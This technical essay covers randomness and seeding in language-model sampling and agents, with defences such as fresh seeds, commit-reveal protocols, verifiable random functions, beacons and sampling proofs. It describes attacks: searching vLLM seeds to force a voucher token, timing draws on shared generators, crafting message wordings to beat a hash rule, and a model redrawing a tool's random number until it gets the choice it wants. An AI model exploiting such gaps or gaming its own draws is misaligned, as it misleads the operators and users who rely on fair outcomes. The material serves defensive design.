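Some searches don't require running the model, because vLLM's random numbers for a seeded request don't depend on the prompt. Suppose a single token at a known position decides whether the customer gets the voucher. The customer can look for a seed that gives this token a very short waiting time. By Liu and Han's formula from the last section, a token with a probability of 1% will be chosen 90% of the time if its waiting time is about 0.001. Roughly one seed in 940 gives a waiting time that short. To raise the token's chance to 99%, the customer would have to search about 10,000 seeds, which takes a computer almost no time.

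The same seed would work for other customers whose answers had the same layout and similar odds, even if their prompts differed. One customer could post the seed on a forum for everyone to use.

Customers who can't set the seed may still be able to gain by timing their requests. If the server uses one generator for everyone, a customer who has worked out its state can calculate how many draws remain before one that favors them. They can wait for other people's requests to use up the earlier draws, then send their own. This is hard on a busy server, but on a quiet one the customer could use up the earlier draws with requests of their own.

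The shop could look for cheating by counting vouchers. Among 10,000 customers it should give out about 100, and rarely fewer than 80 or more than 120. If 100 customers had a winning seed, the total would be close to 200 and the shop would notice. If only ten had one, the total would be about 110, which is well within the normal range.

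## Keeping the draw secret and checking it afterwards

The shop in the last section could stop customers from searching for winning seeds by ignoring any seed they send and drawing its own. But customers would then have to trust the shop's claim that one in 100 gets a voucher. An operator has to hide the random number to keep outsiders from predicting a draw, but usually has to show it to someone to prove that the draw was honest.

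### A fresh seed for every decision

Operating systems supply random numbers that outsiders can't feasibly guess. *When Good Randomness Goes Bad* (Ristenpart and Yilek, 2010) describes how they do this. Software measures physical events that are hard to predict, such as the timing of network packets, mouse movements and small changes in temperature. It then turns the measurements into uniform bits and keeps a pool of them for other programs to use.

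An operator who runs the sampler can seed each call with 128 or 256 fresh bits from this source. The absent-minded driver's two calls then get separate draws, and an opponent who works out one seed learns nothing about the next. The table compares this method with three other defences against outsiders.

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A fresh seed from the operating system for each call | Shared draws, guessable seeds, and predicting later calls from a recovered seed | Cloned machines, and long answers whose opening reveals the seed if the generator is weak or shortens it |
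| A cryptographic generator | Computing later numbers from earlier ones | Short or known seeds, and anyone who can copy the generator's state from memory |
| No requester control over the seed, temperature, cut-offs or token scores | Searching for a winning seed, or forcing an answer | Text in the prompt that changes the model's odds |
| One recorded result per customer | Asking again until the answer suits | Customers with several accounts |

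An operator needs all four, because an opponent can exploit any gap. A fresh seed also has no effect if a cache returns a stored answer or a fixed watermark key replaces the sampler's random numbers.

Customers of a hosted model can move the draw into their own program, since they can't install these defences in the provider's sampler. The model outputs the odds, such as two in three for "left", and the program gets a random number from the operating system and uses it to pick the side. Neither the provider nor anyone who reads the prompt sees the number.

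### Random numbers that an agent fetches for itself

An agent that can run code or call tools can request a random number and act on it. *Do Language Models Mix?* tested this with a tool that returned a number between 0 and 1. In one task, the prompt told the model to choose one of two letters with a given probability, from 1% to 99%. None of the six models did this reliably without the tool, and showing them their earlier choices didn't solve the problem. With the tool, they came close to the stated probabilities.

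The experiment also shows that a model can choose each action half the time and still be predictable. In one version of the matching game, Gemma 4, an open model from Google, chose the first action on the list in all 1,440 replies. The totals were even only because the researchers had swapped the order in half the prompts. An opponent who knew the order could have predicted every choice.

A tool can sample with the odds it is given, but the model still has to choose those odds, and most of the models remained exploitable in the game even with the tool. *Do LLMs Know When to Flip a Coin?* (2025) also separated deciding to randomise from randomising. It found that stronger models randomised more when the prompt told them that uniform random play was the equilibrium.

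Once the number is in the model's context, the sampler has little effect on the answer. If the rule is "left below 0.667" and the tool returns 0.80, a competent model should answer "right" at any ordinary temperature, including zero. The driver's two calls can get different answers even if they share a sampler seed, as long as the model uses the tool in each.

But the number is now in a transcript, and anyone who reads it before the model acts knows the choice. The model may also ignore the result or ask for another. The tool in the experiment allowed up to four draws per decision, so a model that kept drawing until it got a number above 0.667 would choose "right" 80% of the time instead of 33%. An operator can prevent this by having the tool make one draw, apply the odds itself and return only the action, which the program then carries out.

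Some agents have no such tool. In *String Seed of Thought*, Misaki and Akiba (2025) had models write a random-looking string and then calculate a choice from it, for example by adding up the characters' numerical codes and taking the remainder after division. The result can be much less biased than the individual characters. If each code has a 70% chance of being odd, independently of the others, the chance that the sum of ten codes is odd is within 0.01 percentage points of 50%. For choices between two options with unequal odds, the method reduced the gap between the intended and actual frequencies, as measured by a standard statistical distance, by 85% to 98% in five models.

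Having the model write a string before it chooses improves the spread of its choices without adding any randomness. Misaki and Akiba gave every repetition a different sampler seed. With the same seed, the model would write the same string and make the same choice, so an opponent who can replay the model can predict both.

Details in the context, such as the time, an order number or the wording of a message, are worse still, because an opponent may have written them. Suppose the shop's agent hashes each customer's message and gives a voucher if the result falls in the lowest 1%. A customer who knows the rule can test about 100 wordings at home and send one that wins.

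### Cloned and restored sandboxes

Agents often run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage they can do. Many sandboxes are virtual machines, simulated computers that an operator can freeze and copy. A full snapshot of a virtual machine includes its memory, which holds the state of its random number generators. Two machines started from the same snapshot can therefore produce the same random numbers.

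Ristenpart and Yilek showed that this happens in practice. They opened Firefox in a virtual machine, took a snapshot and restored it before each visit to a secure website. In all three trials, Firefox sent two different sites the same secret number, which protects the connection. Moving the mouse by 100 pixels after each restoration prevented the repeat, because Firefox then added new randomness.

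They also attacked Apache, a popular web server, which mixed the current time and a few other values into its generator before handling each connection. They restored the server five times and compared all ten pairs of runs. When the machines ran on VirtualBox, every pair reused the random number in a digital signature. On VMware, between none and six pairs did, depending on the settings. Two signatures that share this number reveal the server's secret signing key. Synchronising the clock didn't reliably help, because restored servers often answered requests before correcting their clocks.

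Reading random numbers from the operating system isn't enough on its own, because restoring a snapshot also restores the system's generator. *Not-So-Random Numbers in Virtualized Linux and the Whirlwind RNG* (2014) found cases in which Linux's generator gave exactly the same bits every time a machine resumed from a snapshot. Starting several machines from one disk image can cause similar trouble. *random numbers are hard even harder in virtual machines* explains that a new machine may have few sources of randomness, and its output can match that of earlier starts until it collects enough randomness.

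Suppose an operator loads Python's `random` module in a sandbox, takes a full snapshot and starts 100 copies, one for each restaurant that a model might inspect. The first call to `random.random()` returns the same number in every copy, which links the 100 decisions just as a shared seed would.

Linux has offered a partial remedy since version 5.18, released in 2022. The host can give each restored machine a new identifier, and the operating system reseeds its generator when it detects the change. This doesn't reseed generators inside running programs, such as Python's `random` module. Agent code should get a new number from the operating system at each decision, as Python's `secrets` module does. Getting the number from a service outside the sandbox is safer, because restoring the sandbox doesn't reset that service.

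Ristenpart and Yilek also propose a way to limit the damage when a random number repeats. The program uses a keyed hash called HMAC to combine the number with details of the task, then uses the result in place of the original number. For an agent, those details could include a unique request number, so that two clones with the same random number would make unrelated draws. The request number has to come from outside the clone, because restoring the snapshot would also reset a counter kept inside it. This protects against reuse, but an opponent who knows both numbers can still compute the result.

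### Committing to a number in advance

None of these defences stops the operator from discarding an unwelcome draw and making another. Suppose a model gives every restaurant a one-in-three chance of inspection, and an owner suspects the city of targeting her.

The city could commit to its seed with a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256, which turns any input into a 256-bit code. Nobody can feasibly recover a long random input from its code or find two inputs with the same code. The city publishes the code before the decision and reveals the seed afterwards. The owner then hashes the revealed seed. If the result matches the published code, the owner knows that the city didn't switch seeds.

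The city can still cheat before it commits. It can privately try seeds until one produces "inspect", which takes three attempts on average, and then publish the hash of that seed. Making the city commit before it knows the prompt may not prevent this, because with vLLM's sampler a seed can favour the same token regardless of the prompt.

*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) measures this kind of search in a system for auditing language models. A provider commits to the intermediate results of a computation, and a hash of the commitment determines which parts an auditor checks. A dishonest provider can invent some results, see which parts the auditor would check, and start again if they include the invented ones. With GPT-2, each attempt took 12.5 milliseconds. At that speed, if only one selection in 100 missed the invented results, the provider would find one in just over a second on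 average.

The remedy is for the owner to contribute a number after the city has committed:

1. The city chooses 0, 1 or 2 at random, adds a long random string and publishes the hash of both.
2. The owner chooses 0, 1 or 2 at random and sends her number to the city.
3. The city adds the two numbers and inspects the restaurant if the sum is divisible by 3.
4. Once the inspection period is over, the city reveals its number and the string, and the owner checks the hash and the sum.

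If the city chose 2 and the owner sends 1, the sum is 3 and she gets an inspection. When either number is uniformly random and independent of the other, the chance of an inspection is exactly one in three. The city can't steer the result because its number is already fixed, and the owner can't because she doesn't know that number. Without the random string, she could find the city's number by hashing 0, 1 and 2 and seeing which matched. For a language model's seed, the two sides would contribute long random numbers and hash them together.

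The order matters because if the owner sent her number first, the city could choose its own to get the result it wanted. *VeriLLM* (2025) describes an audit in which several computers each publish a commitment, and a hash of all the commitments determines what to check. Unless something prevents it, the last computer to publish could read the others' commitments and try different versions of its own to influence what gets checked.

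The city can also abandon the procedure. If it claims a technical fault whenever it dislikes the result, and is allowed to restart once, the chance of an inspection rises from 33% to 56%. Lim and Yong therefore want an independent service to record exactly one commitment per request and tie any retry to the original. In the restaurant case, a rule could cancel the inspection if the city fails to reveal its number.

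The revealed number doesn't show that the odds were one in three. When ordinary code makes the choice from published odds, as in this example, anyone can check the choice with a little arithmetic. When the draw happens inside a language model's sampler, the owner also has to check what the model did with the seed. Doing that with Karvonen and colleagues' replay method requires the model's weights.

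### Proving that a model used the seed

*Sable* (Solberg, 2026) replaces the replay with a cryptographic proof. The client sends a random number with the prompt. The seed is a hash of that number, the prompt, the sampling settings and a commitment to the model's weights, so the server can't choose it freely. The proof shows that every token and every random selection follows from the weights and the seed.

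Proving a 4,096-token sequence from the open model Qwen2.5-32B took Sable 92.5 seconds on one graphics processor and cost about 6 cents. The proof was 135 megabytes and took 19 seconds to check. It applies only if the server runs a version of the model that uses just whole numbers. That version's most likely token matched the ordinary version's 86% of the time.

Solberg notes that a server could keep refusing requests until a client's number produced a seed its operator wanted. Clients could count the refusals, or send their number only after the server has committed to answering.

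Sable is designed to catch a dishonest server and doesn't keep the draw secret from the client. The client knows everything that goes into the seed, and the weights are public, so a customer hoping for the shop's voucher could again search for a winning number in advance. To prevent this, the shop would have to add its own secret number and commit to it before seeing the customer's.

*FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) proposes a system for models with secret weights. The provider commits in advance to a secret sampling key. The random numbers for each request depend on this key, a number from the client and a number from the server. The provider then proves that it used the committed key without revealing the key, so a client can check an answer but can't predict the next one.

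The design still gives the provider some control over individual draws. The provider can try different server numbers until it gets the answer it wants, and Song explicitly excludes preventing this from the system's goals. At the default settings, the proof also tolerates violations of the sampling rule in just under half of an answer's tokens. The check can still catch a provider that substitutes a cheaper model throughout, but a provider could change the one token that decides an inspection.

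Both systems are research prototypes. FlashProve, a proof system from Anthropic, doesn't check random sampling, according to Solberg. By default, each proof checks one token chosen by greedy decoding.

### Verifiable random functions

Verifiable random functions are a standard cryptographic tool for proving a draw without revealing the secret behind it. Micali, Rabin and Vadhan introduced them in 1999, and an internet standard followed in 2023. The operator keeps a secret key and publishes a matching public key. For any input, the operator uses the secret key to compute one random-looking output and a proof that anyone can check with the public key. No other output for that input passes the check.

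The city could publish its public key in January and use the restaurant's licence number and the week as the input. Each decision then has one possible result, which the city can prove later without revealing next week's. The owner can't predict the result without the secret key.

The owner still has to trust that the city didn't choose the key to suit itself. If the city knew all the inputs when it created the key, it could generate many keys and keep the one that would have her inspected most often. If it controlled the input, it could also change a reference number, for example, until it got the result it wanted. The city can't do either if each input includes a number it can't predict.

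### Public beacons and quantum sources

A randomness beacon publishes new random numbers on a fixed schedule. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs one that publishes 512 bits every minute, with a signature and a link to the previous value. Users have to trust NIST not to predict or choose the numbers. Another beacon, drand, is run jointly by several organisations, and nobody can predict or change its output unless enough of them collude.

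A beacon can replace the restaurant owner in the commitment procedure, which saves the city from collecting 100 numbers from 100 owners. The city commits to its secret number and names a future beacon value, and later hashes the two together. Lim and Yong stress that the city must name the value in advance, because an operator who could choose among past values could pick a favourable one. As a similar safeguard, *Verifiable Random Sampling* (2026) lets the person checking a sample set the earliest point at which the sampling may happen.

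If the city used only the beacon's number, owners could calculate who was due for an inspection as soon as the number was published. This would be fine for a lottery, where nobody can do anything about the result, but not for a surprise inspection.

Two experiments published in *Nature* in 2025 addressed another doubt, whether a number was unpredictable before it appeared. In one, researchers from JPMorganChase, the quantum computing company Quantinuum and several laboratories sent problems over the internet to a 56-qubit quantum computer. An ordinary computer could not have faked good answers in the time allowed, so answers that passed the test had to contain new randomness. The team used supercomputers to check the answers and certified 71,313 bits. The guarantee doesn't require trust in the quantum computer, but it assumes limits on a cheater's methods and computing power.

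In the other experiment, NIST and the University of Colorado Boulder built a public beacon from measurements on pairs of entangled photons. The results at two separate stations matched more closely than any instructions fixed in advance could explain. Over its first 40 days, the beacon produced 512 bits in 7,434 of 7,454 attempts. Users have to trust that the stations were properly isolated from each other, but not the inner workings of the photon source or detectors. Several parties keep linked records, which make later tampering visible.

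The owner of the quantum computer saw its answers, and the beacon published its bits, so neither experiment produced numbers that were secret from everyone else. Neither could show that a language model used the numbers correctly.

Verifiable random functions and beacons are already used, especially in blockchains. As of early December 2026, no major model provider appears to offer customers any of these methods for checking how it samples tokens.

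### When to reveal a seed

An operator who wants to allow audits has to record each seed, but anyone who reads a seed before it is used may be able to predict the choice. The operator can avoid this by revealing the seed only after the choice is made, as long as knowing it doesn't help anyone predict a later choice.

| Source of the random numbers | What the operator reveals | What others can then compute |
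|---|---|---|
| A separate random seed for each decision | That decision's seed | That decision only |
| One generator that continues across decisions | The generator's seed | Every later decision, until the operator reseeds it |
| Seeds computed from a secret master key and a decision number | That decision's seed | That decision only, unless the master key leaks |
| A verifiable random function | That decision's output and proof | That decision only |

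For the same reason, a provider can't safely reveal a watermark key while it is still in use.

A hash chain lets an operator commit to many seeds at once. The operator picks a random number, hashes it 1,000 times in a row and publishes the final result. It uses the earlier values as seeds in reverse order, starting with the one just before the final result. When it reveals a seed, anyone can hash it and check that the result matches the value published just before it. Nobody else can work out the next seed, because that would mean reversing the hash. The operator still needs to combine each seed with a number from someone else, since it could have searched for a favourable chain.

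The city has to wait to reveal the seed until the opponent can no longer use the information. If it chooses on Monday for a Friday inspection, revealing the seed on Tuesday ruins the surprise. An owner who isn't due for an inspection also shouldn't learn that until the week is over, because she could stop cleaning. An auditor who needs to check sooner could do so confidentially, but the city would then have to trust the auditor not to warn anyone.

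### Whether physical randomness helps

If a cryptographic generator has a secret, random 256-bit seed, replacing its output with physical noise adds no practical protection against an opponent who can't break the generator. For example, Budinich and Fortnow proved that such an opponent can make only a tiny gain in matching pennies.

Physical randomness is still necessary for the seed, since a program can't create unpredictability. New physical randomness also helps after someone has copied the generator's state or an operator has restored a snapshot. A model facing an opponent with unlimited computing power would need new physical bits, but not many, since 1,000 rounds of matching pennies use only 125 bytes.

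Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues argue in *Indeterminism in Large Language Models* that physical unpredictability is also valuable because computations nobody can repeat may bring AI systems closer to living things. By their own test, though, randomness has a constructive role only if removing it would change how the system behaves. In a game against an opponent who can't break the generator, replacing physical noise with the generator's output would make no noticeable difference.

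The failures that Ristenpart and Yilek collected also suggest that operators should worry more about software than about the source of the noise, since even a quantum source doesn't help if the software fails to use it. A bug in Debian's version of OpenSSL, a widely used security library, disabled its random number generator. Another bug left FreeBSD, an operating system, without any physical randomness for several minutes after each restart.
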